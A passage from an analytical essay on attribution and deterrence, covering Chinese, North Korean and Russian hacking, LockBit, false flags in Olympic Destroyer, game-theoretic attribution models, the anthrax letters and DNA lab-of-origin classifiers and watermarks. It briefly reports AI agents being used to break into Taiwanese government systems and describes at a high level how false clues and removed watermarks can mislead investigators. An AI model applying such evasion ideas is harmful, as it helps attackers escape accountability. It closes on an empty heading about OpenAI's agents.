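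In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies.

FireEye, the security company that owned Mandiant, then reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, to see whether their hacking had changed. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reports that break-ins fell by 90% in two years. By 2016 security companies were seeing no more than ten attacks a month, according to Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016).

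The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The indictment fits the timing much better. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, cited the indictment as one of several causes, along with embarrassment over the 2013 report (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*). The report's effect is harder to judge because Mandiant published it in February 2013, the month FireEye's monthly figures begin, so there is no earlier period for comparison.

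Chinese politics could also explain much of the decline. Xi was cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, who may have included military hackers working on the side. He was also bringing scattered hacking units under central command. The main reorganisation came on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline, though it may have helped sustain it.

The threat of sanctions probably mattered too. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers, and later that year news reports said officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. Reuters places the steepest drop in hacking in the summer before the agreement. FireEye suggests that China may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. But sanctions would have cost Chinese companies money, while the criminal charges did little more than keep five officers from travelling.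 The threat of sanctions may well explain the later drop better than the indictment.

Another possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. Years later, Dark Reading's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Charged, Sanctions Levied by US* quoted John Hultquist of Mandiant calling Chinese hacking "far more narrowly focused and far better than it once was". FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly among its own customers. But some of the decline was almost certainly real, because stealth could explain the whole 90% fall only if FireEye's chance of noticing a break-in had dropped to a tenth of its earlier level within two years.

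The groups reacted differently. One used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced many of its tools after a public report exposed one of them. A third group stopped attacking organisations in the United States but broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using hacked American servers. If American pressure caused that change, it protected American companies partly by shifting attacks to other countries.

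The hacking of American companies did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice charged seven hackers over a campaign that had taken information from American companies, officials and journalists for "well over a decade", so it began before the agreement and continued after it. The Chinese case is the best evidence that naming hackers can help reduce hacking, but the indictment was only one of several pressures, and the improvement did not last.

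### North Korea and Russia carried on

In November 2014 hackers leaked confidential emails from Sony Pictures, and the FBI blamed North Korea the following month. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes the American response as a public accusation and largely symbolic economic sanctions. The United States had no comparable target in North Korea, and a harsher response might have escalated the dispute.

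North Korea's later attacks were far more damaging. In February 2016 its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, and in May 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, with taking part in both attacks and the earlier one. The Cipher Brief suggests that isolation can make hacking more attractive to a country like North Korea, because other governments have few trade and banking links to cut. Sanctions may have added to North Korea's reasons for robbing banks.

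Russia had more to lose economically, but its military intelligence service, the GRU, also kept hacking after being named. In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, a program that had spread from Ukraine the previous June and destroyed data at companies across the world. In October 2019 the GRU disrupted thousands of websites in Georgia. A year later the United States charged six GRU officers over both attacks, and in April 2022 hackers from the same unit tried to cut off electricity in Ukraine. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, so the charges probably had little influence on the decision to attack its power supply.

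The GRU hackers known as Fancy Bear also showed no sign of slowing. According to TechTarget, CrowdStrike found in 2019 that the group had continued its operations despite American indictments and disclosures by Western European governments.

These cases show that naming a state doesn't reliably stop it from hacking, but they can't show what would have happened if it hadn't been named. Governments mostly accuse the countries that attack them most, and those countries would probably have kept attacking either way. North Korea might have attacked more film studios if nobody had identified it in 2014.

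### The unmasking of LockBit's leader

Criminals might be easier to deter than states, because they don't work for a government and need other criminals to trust them. LockBit rented out ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and took a share of each ransom. Its leader valued his anonymity so highly that he offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name.

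In February 2024 police from several countries seized LockBit's servers and took over its website. On 7 May they identified its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. The United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and American prosecutors charged him. Britain's National Crime Agency said that day that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% since February. Naming Khoroshev could not have caused that fall, because it happened before he was named, but the seizure probably did.

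Payments fell afterwards as well. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that LockBit's income dropped by about 79% in the second half of 2024. All ransomware payments fell by only 35% that year. Naming Khoroshev may have contributed for a reason other than fear, because once he was under sanctions, victims who paid LockBit risked breaking the law. Criminals also had good reason to avoid a service that the police had already broken into.

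Many of LockBit's customers moved to other ransomware gangs. Khoroshev stayed out of reach in Russia, and LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025. The police badly damaged LockBit's business, but the figures give little reason to think that naming Khoroshev led him or his customers to give up crime.

### False evidence at the Winter Olympics

Hackers who expect an investigation can try to direct it at somebody else. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, a program later called Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' computers. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), American officials concluded that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, was responsible and had used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion.

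The hackers had also planted a false clue inside the program. Many Windows programs contain a hidden header that records which software tools built them, and part of Olympic Destroyer had a header copied from a known North Korean program. The exact match looked like very strong evidence until researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the header described tools other than the ones that had built the file.

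North Korea was a believable culprit because of the Sony attack and others. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an impostor will tend to imitate an aggressive country whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the victim will already suspect that country when its usual traces appear. Publishing detailed fingerprints is therefore risky, since forgers can copy them. Investigators are safer relying on evidence that a forger would find hard to control, such as the timing of visits to the German wiki.

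Coincidence can also mislead investigators. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action in Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers through a connection in Abu Dhabi. The Defense Department first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Counting indictments, sanctions and attacks

Researchhave counted accusations much more thoroughly than they have measured their effects. The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) found 120 people in the American hacking indictments it examined, of whom 66 had state backing and 54 were criminals. Indictments involving a state averaged 4.71 defendants and criminal ones averaged 2.16, which implies about 14 and 25 indictments respectively. The number of state-backed defendants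 was growing quickly, but that growth measures how active prosecutors were, and hackers may not have changed their behavior in response.

*Persistent Enforcement* (2020) treats criminal charges against hackers as a tool with several aims, and examines cases against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. A related analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that arrests were uncommon, though charges might discourage individual hackers from working for particular governments. Charges could plausibly deter a young programmer who wants to study or travel abroad, but a government can replace that programmer, so deterring one recruit need not reduce the number of attacks. The indictments also describe in detail how an operation worked, and potential victims can use this information to make the same methods less effective, even if the charges deter no one.

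Studies of sanctions reach similar conclusions. The British defence think tank RUSI found that their effects varied widely, and its researcher Gonzalo Saiz said that they "will not deter all malicious cyber activity" but can raise hackers' costs (Computer Weekly). Help Net Security's *Sanctions won’t stop cyberattacks, but they can still “bite”* reports that the best results came from sanctions on businesses that hackers rely on, such as hosting companies and services that disguise cryptocurrency payments. Those businesses have more to lose because they often need access to Western banks and customers, which a hacker in Moscow or Pyongyang often does not.

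The largest set of figures comes from EuRepoC, a European research group that records cyber incidents and who blamed whom for them. Its 2025 dataset covers 3,416 incidents from 2000 to 2024. The vast majority of the incidents it records are eventually attributed, and the average delay before attribution has shortened. Yet incidents keep rising, according to EuRepoC's (2025) announcement of a working paper on European policy subtitled *Why deterrence does not work (yet)*.

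Faster attribution may have deterred some hackers even though the number of incidents did not fall, because other things were probably pushing the number up. More of the world's business moved online, and researchers got better at finding attacks. Governments also make more accusations when attacks increase, so the two would rise together even if each accusation prevented a few attacks. A better test would compare groups that a government had named with similar groups that it had investigated but not yet named. FireEye's figures come closest because they cover the same 72 groups over time, but they don't separate out the groups that had been exposed.

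Even that comparison would miss attacks that nobody attempted. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the world before widespread AI had remarkably few damaging cyberattacks, partly because of deterrence. Intelligence agencies could often identify the culprits, American prosecutors could reach some of them abroad, and governments such as China's and Russia's pressured their own hackers to avoid trouble with other countries. The argument is reasonable, but such attacks may have been rare because few hackers wanted to cause that kind of damage.

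Naming hackers could also reduce hacking slowly, by establishing what governments regard as unacceptable. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* argues this, citing official accusations between 2000 and 2023 and Iran's attack on Albania in 2022. Governments would presumably have to name hackers repeatedly, and they have done so inconsistently. According to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, European governments made no joint attribution in 2025 for any incident aimed at the EU, although Russian and Chinese groups targeted it heavily.

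### How one attacker protects another

In the simple deterrence chain, poor attribution only lowers the expected penalty. Baliga and colleagues show that it also makes each hacker's risk depend on how other hackers behave, because when several might be responsible, a victim judges each by how often the others attack.

Suppose two countries, A and B, might attack a third. When an attack occurs, the evidence points to the right country 80% of the time. The victim retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked.

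If A and B attack equally often, evidence against A is right 80% of the time, and the victim retaliates. Now suppose B attacks twice as often. For every 100 attacks by A there are 200 by B. The evidence points correctly to A in 80 cases and wrongly to A in 40, so the chance that A is guilty is

80 / (80 + 40) = 67%.

That is below 75%, so the victim does not retaliate against A. The evidence and the investigators are as good as before, but B's aggression makes it harder to attribute an attack to A with confidence. Evidence against B is right in 160 cases out of 180, or 89%, so the victim still retaliates against B.

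Once A notices that it is safe, it will attack more, but only up to a point, because each extra attack makes it a more likely suspect. When A attacks at three quarters of B's rate, evidence against A is right 75% of the time and the victim starts to retaliate again. A defender who concentrates on its most aggressive enemy may therefore embolden a quieter one.

By the same reasoning, better detection can lead to more attacks. In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers, Iran is the victim and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran again needs 75% confidence to retaliate, and each possible attacker strikes only when it expects to gain more than it risks.

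At first Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli ones and correctly identifies the last third. Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Evidence pointing to Israel is then right 76% of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate, and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right.

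Iran now buys a system that detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi:

1. Many apparently Saudi attacks are now Israeli, so Iran can't be sure enough to retaliate against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia sees that it is safe and attacks at every opportunity.
3. More of the apparently Israeli attacks are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in those falls to about 62%, and it stops retaliating against Israel too.
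4. Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity.

Iran detects more attacks than before and punishes nobody.

Very strong evidence can also make attacks more likely. Suppose investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but that appears in only some of its attacks. They can be certain North Korea is responsible when they find the code, but when they don't, North Korea seems less likely to be responsible than it did before the discovery, and the victim becomes less willing to act on other clues. In the paper's example, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%. Watermarks could have a similar effect if investigators come to expect a company's mark in everything its model writes, because they may then be too quick to rule the company out when a fraudster has removed the mark.

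The model does not imply that investment in attribution is a waste. Most of the improvements that the paper considers make attacks less likely:

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger | An alarm is better evidence that somebody attacked |
| More attacks detected, with the right attacker identified each time | Stronger | The attacker is more likely to face retaliation, and nobody else gains cover |
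| More attacks detected across the board, with no change in how well investigators identify the source | Stronger | Real attacks make up a larger share of the alarms |
| Attacks go unnoticed where investigators would have blamed the wrong party | Stronger | The real attacker was escaping anyway, and the misleading evidence no longer protects others |
| More attacks detected, but mainly ones whose source is hard to identify | Can be weaker | The new cases cast doubt on evidence that used to be good enough |
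| A near-certain clue that appears in only some attacks | Can be weaker | Its absence makes a guilty party look innocent |

Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating. But it should not promise to retaliate harder after every attack, and it may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Extra threats work best against the attacker who is easiest to deter, who may not be the one who attacks most. This fits poorly with the American strategy of 2018, which concentrated on Russia and China.

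The results depend on the strong assumptions that attackers know roughly how good the defender's evidence is and that the defender would gain from retaliating if it were sure of the culprit. The paper's examples of real attacks show that the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has used it to estimate how many attacks better attribution would prevent or cause.

### When a victim prefers to say nothing

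Edwards and colleagues drop the assumption that retaliation is worthwhile. In their "blame game", an attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that a public accusation would hurt it, or invulnerable. Blaming an invulnerable attacker makes the victim look weak, because people expect the victim to follow up and it has no way to do so. Staying silent also hurts the victim, especially when the public is angry and the culprit seems obvious.

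A victim that knows the attacker is invulnerable should therefore accuse the attacker only if staying silent would do the victim more harm. Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility under construction. Syria probably knew who had done it but had no good way to respond.

A victim is often unsure whether an accusation will hurt. Write g for what it gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, C for what it loses by blaming an invulnerable one and n for the cost of silence. It should accuse if it puts the chance that the attacker is vulnerable above

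(C − n) / (g + C).

With g = 6, C = 10 and n = 2, the victim needs to be more than 50% confident to make an accusation. If a public outcry raises n, the penalty for silence, to 6, the threshold falls to 25%, which makes an accusation much more likely even though the evidence has not improved. Edwards and colleagues see this pressure in the United States' decision in 2016 to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic Party, even though Obama doubted that public shaming would affect Russia's leaders.

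In this model, an attacker that blame can't hurt always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. An attacker that is vulnerable to blame and expects it still attacks if the gain exceeds the harm from being blamed. Better attribution alone rarely changes either decision, so Edwards and colleagues recommend making attacks less profitable or blame more painful. They do see one advantage in better attribution on both sides, because a country that can't tell who is attacking it may decide to strike first.

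Governments can also use the demand for certainty as an excuse for doing nothing. RUSI warns that visible action often stalls when governments insist on first jointly and publicly naming who was responsible. They can still warn victims, block malicious servers and disrupt criminals without agreeing on who that was.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attacks become easier to attribute as the stakes rise. A major operation against a well-defended target takes longer and involves more people and tools, so the attackers have more chances to make mistakes. The victim also has more reason to pay for a long investigation and to retaliate. Lindsay concluded that deterrence can protect high-value targets, while defences are a better investment for lesser ones.

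SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* supports part of Lindsay's argument. Attacks meant to destroy data or disrupt services have attracted more public attributions than other kinds, perhaps because people can see the damage and want someone held responsible. But a country that faces a stream of small intrusions can take little comfort from the argument. Taiwan's security bureau counted an average of 2.4 million attempts a day on government networks in 2024, and no government could investigate each one as thoroughly as an attack that cut off power.

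### Whether AI makes states harder to punish

*Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish, and starts with the case of Taiwan. In early July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days mapping 21 Taiwanese government systems. They took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security company Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used, and Taiwan's digital ministry did not name a source.

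Lee mainly argues that hackers can escape one group of investigators, the model developers, by switching to Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports about criminals who misuse their systems, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but Chinese developers do not. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 reported in August that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for some of the work.

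AI may also remove clues that human hackers leave behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* lists hackers' habits in designing attacks and reusing malicious software among the traces that once identified them. An agent that writes new code for each victim would leave fewer of these traces. In the example with countries A and B, if they attack equally often and the accuracy of the evidence falls from 80% to 74%, the victim stops retaliating against either. A small loss of evidence could likewise stop real governments from retaliating if what they have is already barely strong enough for them to act on.

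The cases Lee describes support the claim about detection better than the claim about punishment. TeamT5 could still connect the DeepSeek users to the Chinese state. Lee also describes QTFY, a group of contractors whose clients included China's security ministry and army. People had built its scanning system years before AI agents could have done so. The group operated from May 2018 to June 2026 and broke into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. In August 2026 the FBI seized the web domains it relied on. Investigators had identified the company, its clients and its tools without an AI provider's logs, but by then the group had been working for eight years.

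## The anthrax letters and the tracing of biological weapons

Someone who attacks with a disease leaves a sample of the weapon behind. Investigators can grow it, read its DNA and compare it with samples from laboratories, so they may have better physical evidence than people who investigate hacking. The best-documented example is the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. The FBI took more than five years to conclude that the bacteria came from a single flask, and during that time it publicly pursued a man it later cleared.

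### From odd colonies to a flask

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. Scientists quickly identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, taken from a cow in Texas in 1981 and shared among researchers since. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 15 laboratories in the United States and three abroad were known to hold it. That ruled out most laboratories, but most of the bacteria in the letters looked genetically the same as ordinary Ames, so the strain alone could not show which laboratory's stock they came from.

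In late November 2001, a technician who was growing spores from the letters noticed that a few colonies had an unusual texture and colour. If mutations had caused the difference, a stock with the same mixture of mutants would be a likely source. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) describes how the FBI and its contractors followed this up:

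1. Geneticists compared the odd colonies with ordinary Ames and found mutations that distinguished them.
2. Outside laboratories developed tests for four of the mutations, labelled A1, A3, D and E.
3. From February 2002 the FBI collected samples of every Ames stock it could locate, mostly by subpoena. Twenty laboratories supplied 1,070 samples.
4. Contractors screened 1,059 of these and got a clear answer on all four mutations for 947.
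5. Eight samples had all four. Laboratory records linked all eight to RMR-1029, a flask of spores at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland.

The flask held a mixture of many separately grown batches, which probably explains why it contained several kinds of mutant. Of the 947 samples, 876 contained none of the four mutations.

The main screening for the first two mutations took place between March 2004 and February 2006, according to a list of the FBI's contracts published by the National Academies Press. By spring 2005 the flask was a likely candidate, and the remaining results came in by early 2007. Much of the delay was unavoidable, because nobody had tests for these mutations in 2001. Reading the genome of the attack bacteria well enough to find them would have cost $500,000 at the time, according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering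 attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020). It costs far less now, so investigators could probably find such mutations much sooner, though they would still have to collect the samples and question the people.

### Why the eight matches were weaker than they looked

The FBI's statistical consultant calculated how many samples would be expected to have all four mutations if the mutations occurred independently. Of the 947 samples, 27 had A1, 16 had A3, 51 had D and 16 had E. Multiplying the four proportions gives a chance of about 0.44 in a million that a sample would have all four, so the expected number of such samples was 0.0004, but the actual number was eight.

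That evidence is weaker than it looks, because it mainly shows that the samples were related. Laboratories had been passing Ames stocks to one another for 20 years, and eight samples from one flask are closer to one match than to eight independent ones. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could calculate a meaningful probability of a coincidental match. It also gave little weight to seven of the eight coming from a single laboratory. That laboratory had supplied 598 of the 947 samples, so it had about a one in seven chance of supplying at least seven of the eight by luck.

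The tests could also miss mutations that were there. When FBI scientists drew 30 new samples from RMR-1029, 16 tested positive for all four mutations, eight for three, five for two and one for only one. Nearly half the samples from the suspected source would have failed to match. The FBI had generally screened only one sample of each stock in its repository, so it could have missed another stock that contained all four mutations. The same mutations might also have arisen separately in different laboratories, a possibility the FBI did not examine rigorously.

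The FBI also asked most scientists to prepare their own samples, which was a weakness because one of them might have been the culprit. Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of RMR-1029, submitted a sample from it in February 2002, but the FBI rejected it because he had used the wrong kind of tube. His replacement sample in April had none of the four mutations. A university in Arizona had kept a duplicate of the rejected sample, and that duplicate later tested positive for all four.

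Prosecutors treated the April sample as a sign of guilt. The National Research Council agreed that it probably had not come from the flask, but put the chance of an innocent explanation at around 1%. That estimate may be too low because it assumes that two negative results were independent, although both came from copies of the same submission.

The Justice Department had said that investigators "conclusively" identified RMR-1029 as the parent of the attack material. The National Research Council concluded that the genetic results were consistent with that but did not prove it, and that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The flask is still the most likely source, since the FBI found no unrelated stock with all four mutations. But the collection was incomplete and the tests often missed mutations, so the anthrax could have come from a source that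 nobody sampled or recognised.

### From the flask to a person

Steven Hatfill worked at the Army institute from 1997 to 1999. The FBI's investigation of him became widely known in August 2002. Eight people had given the FBI his name within the first four months. He had prepared training material about anthrax sent by post, and he had been taking an antibiotic approved for treating anthrax. Both turned out to have ordinary explanations. People in biodefence often wrote such scenarios, and he was taking the antibiotic for a persistent sinus infection.

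At first, agents assumed that anyone with access to the institute's containment laboratories could have taken the strain. Once they settled on RMR-1029, they found that Hatfill never had access to the rooms that held it. The more specific match helped clear him, but only after years of public suspicion. In 2008 the government agreed to pay about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

The flask also led investigators to concentrate on Ivins. According to the US Department of Justice, he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each set of letters was posted, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. Post offices near his home had sold envelopes from the same batch as those used in the attacks. His anthrax vaccine programme had been in trouble, and the attacks revived it. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access to the flask or to samples from it.

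Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges. The case against him never went to trial, and the National Research Council took no view on his guilt. The envelopes are useful evidence because they are independent of the genetic tests. His late nights in the laboratory matter mainly because the flask was there, and ruling out the other people with access proves little if the anthrax came from somewhere else. A mistake about the flask would therefore have weakened much of the other evidence.

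Investigators of an earlier attack worked in the opposite order. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult put *Salmonella* in restaurant salad bars in Oregon and made more than 700 people ill. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) recounts that an informant pointed to the cult, and investigators then matched the bacteria to a tube in its hidden laboratory. The strain had come from a commercial supplier, which had done nothing wrong. An invoice found at the cult's compound linked the supplier to the poisoners.

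### Predicting which laboratory designed a sequence

Neither attacker had genetically engineered the bacteria. If someone released an engineered organism, investigators could also look for the designer's habits. In genetic engineering attribution, a classifier predicts which laboratory designed a DNA sequence, much as other classifiers recognise a chatbot's prose. Genetic engineers choose among many standard parts and ways of joining them, and the combination can be typical of one laboratory even though each choice may be common.

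Researchers have mostly tested the idea on plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The nonprofit Addgene stores plasmids from laboratories around the world and records who deposited each one. Nielsen and Voigt trained a neural network to look for short patterns in the plasmids' DNA sequences and score every laboratory as a possible source. Alley and colleagues used a larger version of the collection and a different kind of network, and added six simple facts about each plasmid, such as its host's growth temperature. They also avoided splitting plasmids known to derive from one another between the training and test data, because that would have made the task too easy.

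In 2020 a public competition, the Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge, used almost the same data. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the 299 teams that submitted entries. In the table below, top-one accuracy is how often the classifier's first choice was the right laboratory, and top-ten accuracy is how often the right laboratory was among its first ten choices.

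| Classifier | Plasmids | Laboratories | Top-one accuracy | Top-ten accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 36,764, from a collection of 42,364 | 827 | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 81,834 | 1,313, plus a group for all smaller depositors | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Competition winner (Crook and colleagues) | 81,833 | the same | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined (Crook and colleagues) | 81,833 | the same | 83.1% | 95.1% |

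Guessing among 827 laboratories would be right about 0.12% of the time, so even the first result was impressive. But an ordinary search for the most similar sequence in the collection, with no machine learning, ranked the right laboratory first just over 65% of the time on the larger dataset. Alley and colleagues' 70% is a modest gain over that, which suggests that much of the success comes from laboratories reusing their own DNA. The competition produced a clearer improvement. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate method that put the right laboratory in its top ten 90% of the time and beat Nielsen and Voigt's approach with a tenth of the data.

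Investigators may get more from these classifiers by ruling laboratories out. The competition winner's list of the 11 most likely laboratories included the right one at least 95% of the time, but reaching 99% required a list of 299. Combining the four prizewinners cut that list to 177, so an investigator could set aside more than 1,100 of the 1,314 categories with a 1% risk of discarding the true source. The anthrax investigators, who did preliminary investigations of 1,040 people, would have welcomed a reduction on that scale.

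The classifiers' stated confidence is less reliable. For the first three prizewinners, it differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A court should not take a figure such as "90% certain" from one of these programs at face value. Alley and colleagues reduced their own model's average gap to 1.6 points by adjusting the model after training, so the problem can be fixed, at least for plasmids like those in the collection.

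### Secret laboratories and natural germs

A public collection contains the work of people who want credit for it, so a classifier trained on one has no examples from a secret weapons laboratory, just as outsiders had no sample of OpenAI's unreleased prototype. Even in the larger dataset, about 65% of the 3,751 laboratories had deposited too few plasmids for a classifier to learn to recognise them individually, so the researchers put them all in a single group. A classifier would at best put a secret laboratory's work in that group too, and at worst attribute it to an innocent laboratory that had published some of the same parts.

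A classifier might still identify the country. Alley and colleagues could tell American plasmids from foreign ones about 84% of the time, and named the right country for 75.8% of the foreign ones. But Americans had deposited more than half the collection, and results were poor for many countries with few deposits. A secret programme could also use parts published abroad, so a classifier might get its country wrong for the same reason it might get its laboratory wrong.

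The classifiers have mostly learned from plasmids, which are much simpler than the whole genome of a virus or bacterium. Alley and colleagues call for testing them on whole genomes and against people who try to disguise their work. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) warns that an attacker might imitate another laboratory's style, as the Olympic Destroyer hackers copied a clue from North Korean software. Lewis and colleagues add that imitation takes extra effort and may leave its own traces. They also warn that a classifier could attribute a natural germ to an "engineer", so investigators first need separate evidence that somebody altered it.

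Even a correct match identifies only who designed the sequence. Someone else may have ordered, stolen or copied it. Nielsen and Voigt compare this to finding a Duracell battery in a bomb, which would not show that a Duracell employee built the bomb.

Nielsen and Voigt expected attribution to get easier as designs became more complex. AI design tools could make it harder if many laboratories use the same model, because their sequences may then show the model's patterns rather than each laboratory's own. Some researchers therefore want the model to add a deliberate mark. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) proposes two watermarks for models that write DNA. The first, DNAMark, relies on the fact that cells read DNA three letters at a time and that several triplets can stand for the same building block of a protein. The software favours some of these interchangeable triplets over others, much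 as a text watermark favours some words, and leaves the protein unchanged. The second, CentralMark, carries over into the protein made from the DNA, so an investigator might be able to detect it without the original sequence.

Two proposals from October 2026 continue this work. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026) concerns marks that don't depend on their position in the sequence, which could help when only a fragment survives. *MARCO* (2026) adds a mark to the protein structures that a model designs, without retraining the model, and reports that the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark can also carry a message that could in principle identify an account. But all these marks depend on the designer using software that adds them, so they would be most useful for tracing an accident or a careless customer and least useful against a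 state that builds its own tools.

### Accusations that changed little

Lewis and colleagues argue that better attribution would deter attackers who choose biological weapons because they are easy to hide, and would give careless researchers more reason to prevent leaks. They accept that attribution would not deter an attacker who wants to claim responsibility, or a government that expects to escape the consequences through disinformation. The argument is sensible, but they give no example of an attack or accident that the fear of being traced prevented.

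The argument that tracing deters is more convincing for carelessness. A laboratory, much like an AI developer, has a reputation, a budget and a licence to lose. Lewis and colleagues mention the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, which investigators attributed to a leaking pipe at a research site. An institution that knows a leak can be traced to it has a reason to prevent one. The 1977 influenza pandemic is less encouraging. Its strain closely resembled samples from the 1950s, which suggests that people caused it, but no laboratory has accepted responsibility.

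The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme through more than a decade of public suspicion, although it had joined the treaty that banned such weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but Moscow maintained this explanation until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

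The case is weak evidence that attribution fails to deter, because the Soviet Union never faced certain attribution or a serious penalty. It is better evidence that attribution depends heavily on access. Outside scientists who visited in 1992 worked out where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They needed only addresses and weather records, but the Soviet government had controlled access to the city and the witnesses.

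The "yellow rain" affair shows what can happen when a government accuses too early. In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal poisons in Southeast Asia, where refugees had described a yellow substance falling from the sky. Early tests on a few samples seemed to confirm this, but other laboratories mostly failed to find the poisons. Biologists then showed that the yellow spots were largely pollen from wild honeybee droppings. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, though many scientists reject it. If there was no attack, there was nothing to deter, and a doubtful accusation makes it easier for a guilty government to dismiss later accusations.

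Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the strongest case that attackers should expect to be identified. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they examined a decade of terrorist attacks. When an attack on the United States or a major ally killed ten or more people, investigators identified the group responsible 97% of the time. Lieber and Press argue that finding the group's sponsor would then be fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. A government that understood this would be almost as reluctant to give a nuclear weapon to terrorists as to use one itself.

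The argument applies less well to biological weapons. Nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for a natural event, whereas doctors first took some of the 2001 anthrax infections for spider bites. Very few countries can supply a nuclear weapon, but a disease can come from many laboratories or from nature. The 97% figure also comes from attacks that went ahead, so the likelihood of being identified did not deter the groups that carried them out. Lieber and Press's claim is about sponsors, who risk losing their country.

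The anthrax investigation may have deterred some people with access to dangerous germs. In 2001 a scientist could reasonably have assumed that nobody could tell one stock of the Ames strain from another, and that assumption is no longer safe. But there are too few attacks to measure any effect. Nielsen and Voigt count only two confirmed biological attacks in the United States, in 1984 and 2001. If such attacks happened at random about once every 20 years, there would be a 37% chance of a 20-year period with none. If better tracing halved the rate, that chance would rise to 61%, only about 1.65 times as high, so 20 years without an attack would be weak evidence that tracing deters.

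## What OpenAI and xAI did after their systems were identified

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026 and said so publicly the next day, so its conduct before and after can be compared. Nobody needed to trace the sexualised images of real people that xAI's chatbot Grok made that winter, because Grok posted them from its own account on the social network X.

### What the admission cost OpenAI

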